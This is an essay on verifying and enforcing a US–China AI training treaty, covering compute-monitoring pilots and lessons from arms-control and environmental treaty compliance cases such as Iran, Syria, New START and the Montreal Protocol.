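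Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes pilots by two small companies. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that taps the network on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes samples of their work. Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers in a research cluster with monitoring equipment and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Both accounts come from the builders and describe the designs, so they do not yet show how often either system would detect cheating. Lucid's arrangement is more useful for a treaty because a verification device needs to be tested by people who try to defeat it and can publish its failures.

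### Ready for a modest agreement?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, and others would need major investment. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the report projects that rules on AI development in data centres will be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

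Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing scheme by Brundage and co-authors (2026), who called its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The top level combines surprise visits, hardware checks and destructive tests of sample chips.

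These views are easier to reconcile once the treaty's terms are specified. A treaty that required only notice of runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could begin, using today's technology, with a chip register, cameras, limits on links and inspectors who read the code when something looked wrong. But code is one of the things the United States and China would least like to show each other, and inspectors would need the most access in the early years, before the tools that protect secrets were ready. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could easily decide whether verification is workable.

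A ban would be harder to verify if a government badly wanted to break it. Scher and Thiergart assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. The most effective disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' study required roughly two to four times as much computing. That might deter a company, but a determined government could afford the extra computing. I think existing tools are good enough to start a notification agreement, but not yet for a ban that depends on them alone.

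### Why rivals would build the tools together

A monitoring device can also be used for spying. China would worry that an American-built network tap in its data centres contained a hidden transmitter or an off switch, while the United States would worry that a Chinese-built tap ignored certain traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, open design and perhaps develop it together. Each country could scan the devices before installation and take a random sample apart.

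A drawback of joint work is that each side learns the weak points of the device meant to catch it cheating. A good design should still work when these are known, since a government that wanted to cheat would study the device anyway. It is also better to find a flaw during a test than after both countries have relied on the device and cut back their own programmes.

Amodo cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which let each government try out the equipment on the other's territory before relying on it.

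There is some political interest in doing the same for AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support developing verification technology now so that slowing down is an option, though they are unsure whether it would do more good than harm. The Institute for Progress, which published their full report, recommends preparing verification measures through the US–China dialogue and having national AI institutes build technical capacity together.

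The two countries could run the first joint test on a few racks of chips instead of in a frontier data centre. The chips would run a publicly available model, so neither government would have to expose a secret one. With the same taps and meters attached, each side's engineers could take turns hiding a training run while the other side tried to find it, and both governments would see the same failures.

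## How arms control treaties deal with breaches

When inspectors or sensors find something wrong, a treaty body has to decide whether it is a breach and how to respond. The IAEA and the OPCW can demand a correction and withdraw some of a member's rights, but they have to refer the case to the United Nations Security Council for anything harsher. The United States and China can each veto action there, so referral could not force either of them to comply with an AI treaty. The other parties would have to respond themselves, and states have had mixed success doing so when Iran, Syria and Russia broke their arms control obligations.

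### From an inspector's report to a penalty

| Step | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Inspectors tell the Director General, who informs the Board | The Director-General informs the Executive Council |
| Finding | The Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance | The Council reviews the case and can pass it to the Conference |
| Demand | The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach | The Council asks the state to put things right by a deadline |
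| Loss of rights | The Board can cut off assistance, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's privileges | The Conference can suspend rights, such as voting |
| Referral | The Board reports to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly | The Conference, or in urgent cases the Council, takes the matter to the same two UN bodies |

A binding decision by the Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. The Council can then order sanctions or authorise force, but each UN member has to apply the sanctions itself.

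Inspectors establish facts, and governments decide whether those facts amount to a breach. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material in Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is a technical finding about missing information, and the agency would have to report the same thing whether Iran were building a bomb or the uranium lay untouched under rubble. A finding of non-compliance, by contrast, comes from a vote of governments with allies and interests, and the accused state can always call it political.

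An AI treaty could make that complaint harder to defend by requiring the secretariat to publish its evidence and its level of confidence before the council votes. A government that voted against a finding would then have to explain what was wrong with the evidence.

### Iran

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites, and IAEA inspectors began to investigate. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. It reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions, and this time Russia and China voted in favour. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran continued, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006, fifteen months after the Board's finding, and added three more rounds by 2010.

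In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues describe how Iran kept to the limits at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, and then reduced its compliance as American pressure grew.

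The deal's negotiators expected that Russia or China might one day block new sanctions, so they included a "snapback" clause. Any participating government could complain to the Security Council of a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. If none passed, the old sanctions returned automatically, so Russia and China could not veto their return.

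Only participants in the deal could trigger the clause. When the United States tried to do so in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that it had lost that right when it left the deal.

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to the IAEA report published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

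Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the clause would have expired.

Russia and China denied that UN sanctions on Iran were back in force, and a year later they weakened the restored sanctions by blocking the panel of experts meant to monitor them. Extending the panel's mandate required an ordinary Security Council vote, which permanent members can veto. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted for the extension and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, as reported in Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

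Meanwhile the Board had put off reporting its June 2025 finding to the Security Council. The IAEA's Statute provides that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but sets no deadline. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* counts three postponements. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to refer Iran by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably stop the Council from acting on it.

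The Board took 454 days to refer the breach after finding it, long enough for five consecutive 90-day AI training runs. Referral led to sanctions in 2006 mainly because the permanent members of the Security Council agreed that Iran should stop enriching uranium. By 2026 they disagreed about almost everything to do with Iran, and the same procedure produced nothing.

Iran still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA Board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador has called safe access "materially impossible" after the strikes, while the IAEA's director general says no technical obstacle remains. Iran's president said in September that his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according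 to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but has been unable to check.

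The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. An attack on a data centre could backfire similarly. It would destroy the chips, but a copy of the model might survive elsewhere, and the host would be unlikely to let inspectors back in to look for it.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation then destroyed. The OPCW (2026) reported that inspectors had also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list. But the list was incomplete, and Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons.

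In 2013 the Security Council resolved to impose measures on Syria if it broke its obligations. Three Western members proposed sanctions in February 2017, but Russia and China vetoed them. Later that year Russian vetoes ended the mandate of a joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying who had used chemical weapons. In 2018 the OPCW's members replaced it with the OPCW's own team, created by the contested 82–24 vote described earlier.

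In April 2020 the new team reported on three attacks on the town of Lataminah in March 2017. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions used for the attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

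On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office. The OPCW had never punished a member in this way before, and the vote came four years after the attacks. Syria remained bound by the convention and could still attend meetings.

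The penalty did little to change the government's behaviour, probably because a government fighting for survival does not care much about its vote at the OPCW. Serious cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities opened sites, handed over documents and let inspectors interview former weapons experts. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in June Syria added new sites and munitions to its declaration.

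Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after completing every step the Council had demanded. By late June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues raised by the secretariat were still open. But in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference had already allowed the Council to restore Syria's rights after "taking into account any progress made", and added that the decision set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

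Relaxing the original condition weakened it, but was a sensible way to reward a new government for correcting its predecessor's breaches. An AI treaty could avoid such exceptions by letting the council restore rights in stages, as the state completes each part of the correction.

Losing voting rights would probably matter even less to the United States or China than it did to Assad. Suspension is a stronger penalty when members get something valuable from the treaty, such as shared research or access to chips. Environmental treaties have used trade restrictions and funds to similar effect.

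### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The two countries exchanged data and notified each other of weapons movements, and each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. A joint commission met to settle disputes but could decide only by consensus, so no treaty body could find either country in breach if that country objected.

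The United States and Russia paused inspections under New START in 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them restart. The US State Department reported to Congress in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by blocking inspections and failing to attend meetings of the treaty's consultative commission. The next month, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He blamed Western support for Ukraine, which was unrelated to whether the United States was complying with the treaty.

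The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid, since the treaty allowed withdrawal but had no clause for suspension. It then withheld its own data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could check the other's warheads on site. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

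American retaliation was proportionate, but it gave Russia little reason to reopen its bases to inspectors, since the Russian government had already decided to do without inspections. Losing inspections would be worse under an AI treaty, because satellites can still count missile silos after inspectors leave but reveal little about a data centre's work. This is another reason to treat a prolonged refusal of inspection as a breach in itself.

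New START also shows that a dispute about another issue can end verification that was working. The United States and China disagree about Taiwan and trade, among other things. An AI treaty could state that such disputes do not justify suspending inspections, though a determined government would ignore this.

### A breach nobody could inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and expanded a large secret weapons programme, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

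In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. It let parties complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The truth about the Soviet biological weapons programme came largely from defectors, starting with the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

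Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the proposal in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets, and AI developers could raise the same objection. Inspectors might have missed some Soviet laboratories, as the OPCW missed weapons in Syria. But the OPCW's staff could at least compare Syria's declaration with what they found and keep a list of the discrepancies. After the suspicious outbreak at Sverdlovsk, other governments had no agreed way to check the Soviet explanation.

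### Leaving with notice

A state can also leave a treaty before doing what the treaty forbids. Most arms control treaties allow this if the state gives notice and explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, as New START did, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave in February 2019 before leaving that August. No council can reject a state's reasons, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 based on its own judgment of what its interests required.

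Ninety days is short for building a nuclear weapon from scratch but long in AI development. Suppose State B gives notice under an AI treaty with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and has the same chips as in the earlier examples:

| Chips | Possible in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | One run of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 32,000 | One run at the 10<sup>26</sup> limit |
| 200,000 | Six runs at the limit, one after another |

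Better algorithms would add a little over 90 days, but the number of chips matters much more. At the middle estimate by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 23% in that time. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would fall by 36%.

The treaty still binds B during the notice period. If B obeys it, B can install chips and prepare data but must wait until day 91 to start a 90-day run, which would finish around day 180. The other parties have the same time to prepare. If B cheats by starting the run on the day it gives notice, the model will be finished when the notice period ends, about 90 days sooner.

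Inspectors are therefore most useful after a state has announced that it is leaving. The treaty should preserve their access throughout the notice period and perhaps expand it automatically. It could also require a departing state to return equipment it received through its membership, though recovering it might be difficult. A year's notice would give inspectors more time to catch a state that began prohibited work before its withdrawal took effect. But a government that expected a decisive lead from one training run would be unlikely to respect any notice period.

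### When the violator has a veto

If the United States or China broke an AI treaty, it could veto UN Security Council sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

An accused great power can also avoid much of the procedure before that point. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and it imposed its own sanctions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) reports that the OPCW did not officially investigate the alleged violations.

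The most credible threat against a great power is reciprocity. If B trains a forbidden model, A stops observing the limit as well. A can do this without a vote by the Security Council or anyone else, and B knows that A has the means. However, abandoning the limit hurts everyone who wanted it, including countries that had no part in the breach. The treaty could provide for a milder response first, such as letting A match the size of B's training run while the rest of the agreement stays in place.

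The law of treaties lets parties suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach. In a treaty with many members, a party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret AI advance might. But the Vienna Convention says the party should give at least three months' notice except in cases of special urgency, so an AI treaty would need its own, much faster rule.

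The snapback clause is a promising model because it would work without the Security Council. Restraint would lapse 30 days after a preliminary report of a breach unless a double majority in the treaty's council, or both governments in a two-party treaty, voted to keep it. In the earlier inspection example, the preliminary report arrived on day 35 of B's 90-day training run, so the other parties would be free to act on day 65, with 25 days of the run left. With the 60-day council debate, they would have waited until day 95. But a false alarm could end a working treaty if the council could not agree in time. A government that wanted to leave could also make a complaint in bad faith, so the trigger should require evidence from the secretariat.

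Other countries could add pressure by refusing to sell chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud services to the country in breach. This would work better against China than against the United States, because many of the countries that supply the chip industry are American allies. China therefore has good reason to see a treaty enforced this way as one-sided.

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. A penalty that applies whatever China does gives China no reason to comply. American negotiators could instead offer to relax some controls in return for verified compliance and restore them after a breach, much as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal traded relief from sanctions for inspections. But China would keep any chips it bought while the controls were relaxed, and those chips would make a later breach easier.

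Targets tend to find ways around unilateral sanctions. On 23 November 2026 the United States sanctioned 30 more companies and individuals accused of helping Iran evade earlier measures. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the US Treasury had identified about $14.7 billion in financial activity potentially linked to this network since January 2025. Force is an even worse option between nuclear powers, although the draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would permit it.

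### Warning without punishment

A warning can be valuable even if nobody punishes the violator, because it gives the other parties time to protect themselves. Suppose A learns of B's training run only when it ends on day 90. If A then needs 90 days to train its own model, it finishes 90 days behind B. If A instead receives the preliminary report on day 35 and takes 10 days to start, it finishes on day 135, 45 days behind B. In the stag hunt calculation near the start, the only penalty was a return to the ordinary race, yet detection made restraint worthwhile at a much lower level of trust.

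This depends on A having chips, data and staff ready to respond. Most countries could not start a frontier training run in 10 days or at all. They could use a warning to strengthen their computer networks or pressure their allies, but would depend on A's response.

Wasil reaches a similar conclusion about the IAEA as a model. He values its inspectors because they give governments information from a source that many of them trust. He is more doubtful about enforcement, which depends on whether the major powers support it, and he expects compliance to rise and fall with their relations. (He goes too far in saying that the OPCW can remove a member, since the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids depriving a party of its membership.)

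Events since he wrote mostly support him. Syria's corrected declaration confirmed that the original one was incomplete, as the OPCW's staff had maintained for years. Their work did not stop Assad, but it gave the next government and the inspectors a list of questions to start from. In Iran, the loss of inspections has left even the countries that bombed the nuclear sites unsure what happened to the uranium.

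Wasil also argues that an AI agreement would need to last only until researchers learn how to build and control much more capable systems safely, and he suggests they might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do so. That looks optimistic if the treaty does not limit hardware growth, since the pause in Gan's model could be supported for less than 19 months.

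## How environmental treaties secure compliance

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate, and its parties have suspended a member's trading rights for non-compliance only once. Even so, they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They rely on yearly reports, a committee that works with governments struggling to comply, a fund for developing countries and a ban on trade with countries outside the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a harsher formal penalty, which Canada escaped by leaving. An AI treaty could restrict access to chips much as Montreal restricted trade, but the threat would deter China less than it would most other countries.

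### Reports, plans and money

Each of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties reports every year how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported. By July 2026 all of them had reported for every year up to 2023, and only Armenia had not done so for 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026).

The Implementation Committee has ten parties, elected for two years from across the world's regions. It takes up a case when another party complains, when the secretariat notices a problem in the data, or when a government reports itself. Under the procedure published by UNEP, the committee seeks "an amicable solution" and recommends steps to the annual Meeting of the Parties, which decides what to do. It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and a secretariat official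 said in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had never done so.

The procedure is slow. An accused party has at least three months to reply, and the secretariat may take six months to pass a complaint to the committee, which is long enough for two 90-day AI training runs.

In 2025, Israel reported that it had exceeded its Montreal Protocol limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of refrigerants. It had consumed 4.33 tonnes in 2024 against a limit of 1.60, with each tonne weighted by the damage it does to ozone. The government said it had lifted import limits for defence and medical equipment during the war. It submitted an action plan, and its consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025.

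Other cases involve more bargaining, or turn out to be simple mistakes. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines exceeded its limit on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs and warm the climate, and proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The other parties rejected that date as too late, and the country submitted a new plan to comply by 2027. Zambia found that it had counted some refrigerant blends twice, and its corrected figures were within the limit.

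In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of moving to permitted chemicals. A government that admits to a problem may therefore get money to fix it, which gives it more reason to report honestly. Rich and developing countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee.

The parties refill the fund every three years. They provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026, but in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million carried over. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

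The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three responses to a breach of the Montreal Protocol: assistance, cautions and the suspension of rights. The parties first used suspension in November 2025, when they banned all HCFC trade with North Korea after several cautions. North Korea had reported producing 24.77 tonnes of HCFCs in 2023, when it was supposed to produce none, and consuming 57.76 tonnes, when its limit was 33.20, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*. The protocol's fund had approved $23.6 million to help North Korea comply, but UN sanctions stopped the work, and North Korea blames the sanctions for its failure.

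The ban on exporting HCFCs to North Korea may change little. No party had reported any such exports since 2021, yet North Korea reported consuming 51.43 tonnes in 2024 and producing only 21.61. Because the Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, those figures imply net imports of about 30 tonnes. Either the figures are wrong or someone is supplying North Korea without reporting it, and a supplier who hides shipments will probably ignore the ban too.

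### Closing the market to outsiders

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules pressed non-members to join. *Article 4*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, required members to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. Members must also discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making these chemicals, and may not offer new subsidies for such exports. The pressure grew with each new member, because non-members lost another supplier and another customer.

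A non-member can keep trading if the parties agree that it meets the same limits and has submitted data to show this. This exception makes the rule easier to defend, since a country can avoid the ban without joining the protocol. However, a country that joins the protocol but not a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals the amendment covers.

The parties apply these rules to members' exports. South Korea exported about 55 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 2009 to a state that had not joined the relevant amendment, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16* found it in non-compliance. By then, South Korea had taken measures to stop such exports.

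The trade ban on HFCs does not start until 2033. The parties added these gases to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which 176 of the 198 had ratified by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The future ban may have encouraged some parties to join, but the fund also did, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

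### The CFC-11 emissions nobody reported

Factories once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010, and governments were reporting almost none. In May 2018, *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, by Montzka and colleagues, showed that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. The estimate came from measurements of the atmosphere, where the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as before.

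A year later, Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019). They combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind models and found about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world had no station close enough.

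The Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam companies, several of which admitted using the gas. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. Global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018, roughly back to their level before the rise.

Scientists and campaigners supplied the evidence of the breach, which the Montreal Protocol's compliance committee had not discovered. At their November 2018 meeting, the parties asked their scientific panels to investigate and called on governments to share information. They never formally found China in non-compliance, and China did its own enforcement. The protocol also had an indirect effect, because its ban on production made any new source suspicious and the Chinese government had already accepted a duty to stop it.

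A similar gap exists for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making another refrigerant. In November 2025 scientists told the parties that atmospheric measurements indicated 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes more emissions than reports and industry estimates could account for, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). A year later the parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on arrangements for hosting new monitoring stations.

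Under an AI treaty, the nearest equivalent to atmospheric sampling would be checking chip makers' sales against the register. A mismatch could show that chips were missing but, as with the HFC-23 gap, not which country had them, especially if they had been resold several times.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Its compliance committee had a facilitative branch to help parties and an enforcement branch to apply consequences (UNFCCC 2005). For every tonne by which a party exceeded its allowance, the enforcement branch would subtract 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period.

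A country that exceeds its limit by 10 million tonnes loses 13 million tonnes from its next limit, so a limit of 480 million becomes 467 million. The extra 3 million works like interest on a loan. The country must also submit a plan to return to compliance, and it loses the right to sell allowances to others.

This penalty depends on the violator's cooperation. Governments negotiate their own future limits, so a country expecting to lose 13 million tonnes can ask for a limit 13 million tonnes higher. A country that refuses to accept another limit has no allowance to subtract from.

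Canada had agreed to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. Its environment minister said complying would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011 Canada gave one year's notice of withdrawal, and the withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the five-year period ended. The enforcement branch never ruled on its excess emissions.

The branch had more success with smaller breaches by countries that wanted to stay in the treaty. A compliance committee report, UNFCCC (2008), includes decisions on Greece and on an earlier Canadian case. Greece lost access to emissions trading for about seven months because its system for measuring emissions was inadequate, and regained access after improving it.

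A Kyoto-style penalty would work poorly for AI. A treaty body could subtract 1.3 FLOP from a country's future allowance for every FLOP over the limit, but the country would already have the forbidden model. If that model gave it a large lead, the country would have even less reason to remain in the treaty and accept the penalty.

### Two later answers to Kyoto's problem

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own climate target and faces no penalty for missing it. But it must submit a new target every five years and report its emissions and progress under common rules, and outside experts review the reports. A committee of twelve can take up a case when a party fails to submit a target or a required report, but it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and cannot rule that a target is too weak.

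The Seoul commitments let each company set its own threshold, much as the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. Paris also requires common reporting, so outsiders can at least compare what governments have done. Nearly every country has stayed in the agreement, but the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026, so removing penalties did not eliminate the risk of withdrawal.

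The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), in force since 1975, uses penalties far more readily than either climate treaty. When a country lacks adequate wildlife laws, repeatedly fails to report or ignores advice on a threatened species, the convention's Standing Committee can recommend that all other parties suspend trade with it in some or all of the listed species. Dozens of countries have faced suspensions, which the other parties carry out by refusing permits at their borders.

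In March 2023 CITES recommended that countries suspend commercial trade with Mexico in every listed species over the poaching of one fish, the totoaba. The nets used to catch it also drown the vaquita, the world's rarest porpoise. The suspension threatened much larger export industries, such as reptile leather, which gave Mexico a strong reason to act quickly. Mexico submitted an acceptable plan within weeks and the suspension ended, although the plan did not guarantee that the poaching would stop.

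### Cannot comply or will not comply

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about why sanctions are rare in treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. On this managerial view, most breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change an economy. They therefore argue that treaty bodies should clarify the rules, ask questions and provide help, because punishment is expensive to organise and often fails to address the cause.

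In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accept that compliance is high and penalties are rare, but think this may be because most treaties require little. They measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating while others comply, and the larger the penalty needed to deter cheating.

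A training limit of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP illustrates their point. A site with 100,000 of the chips from the earlier examples would need 79 years to reach it, so almost every government would comply, but the treaty would achieve almost nothing. If the limit were lowered to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, governments could gain by cheating. The more they could gain from a secret breakout, the more likely detection would have to be to deter them, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma.

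Montreal's record supports parts of both arguments. Zambia needed better bookkeeping, and a penalty would have been pointless. The Chinese foam makers knew that CFC-11 was illegal and used it because it was cheap, so somebody had to inspect their factories and close them down. Montreal was also fairly deep, since it ended the use of chemicals on which whole industries relied. But affordable substitutes made compliance easier each year, which reduced the gains from cheating. A country that forgoes a more capable AI model may have no substitute for it.

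Some treaty bodies try to judge case by case whether a party is unable or unwilling to comply. A compliance committee under the Convention on Biological Diversity thought that measures against repeated breaches should not usually apply to a party still working towards compliance. An AI treaty could use the same test for late chip counts or faulty meters. The test would be too lenient for a secret training run, because a government can promise to improve while the run continues.

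### Chips, cloud services and model access

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rule almost clause by clause. Members would sell AI chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing only to other members and to non-members that observed the same limits and admitted inspectors. Countries that wanted data centres would then have a reason to join, or at least to comply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treaty costs a country 10 units a year in lost opportunities and inspection, and that foreign chips and cloud services are worth 40 units a year to it. If members refuse to supply non-members, joining becomes worthwhile once members control more than a quarter of the country's supply. A small group of countries could easily pass that level. American companies design most of the leading chips, factories in Taiwan make most of them, South Korean companies supply much of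 the memory, and the most advanced chipmaking machines are Dutch.

Taiwan is a difficult case because China claims it as its territory and opposes its membership of treaties between states. The treaty might have to regulate Taiwan's chip factories through export licences for the American and Dutch equipment they depend on. If Beijing accepted this, Taiwan could comply without signing, much as the Montreal Protocol allows non-members to do.

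The rewards differ in what a country keeps if it later breaks the rules:

| Reward for joining | What the country keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| Right to buy AI chips | The chips already delivered, which may work for years |
| Rented cloud computing | Any models it has trained and copied out |
| Use of advanced models on the developer's servers | What it learned or built with them |
| Money for registers, meters and trained staff | The equipment and the skills |

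Chips are the most attractive reward and also the riskiest, because a country could use them to break the treaty. The Montreal Protocol's fund made cheating less useful, since a factory that had converted to a substitute no longer needed the banned chemical. Cloud access would be safer than chips, as the provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut it off within hours. Money for compliance carries little risk and would suit countries that want to join but lack the staff to count chips or read meters.

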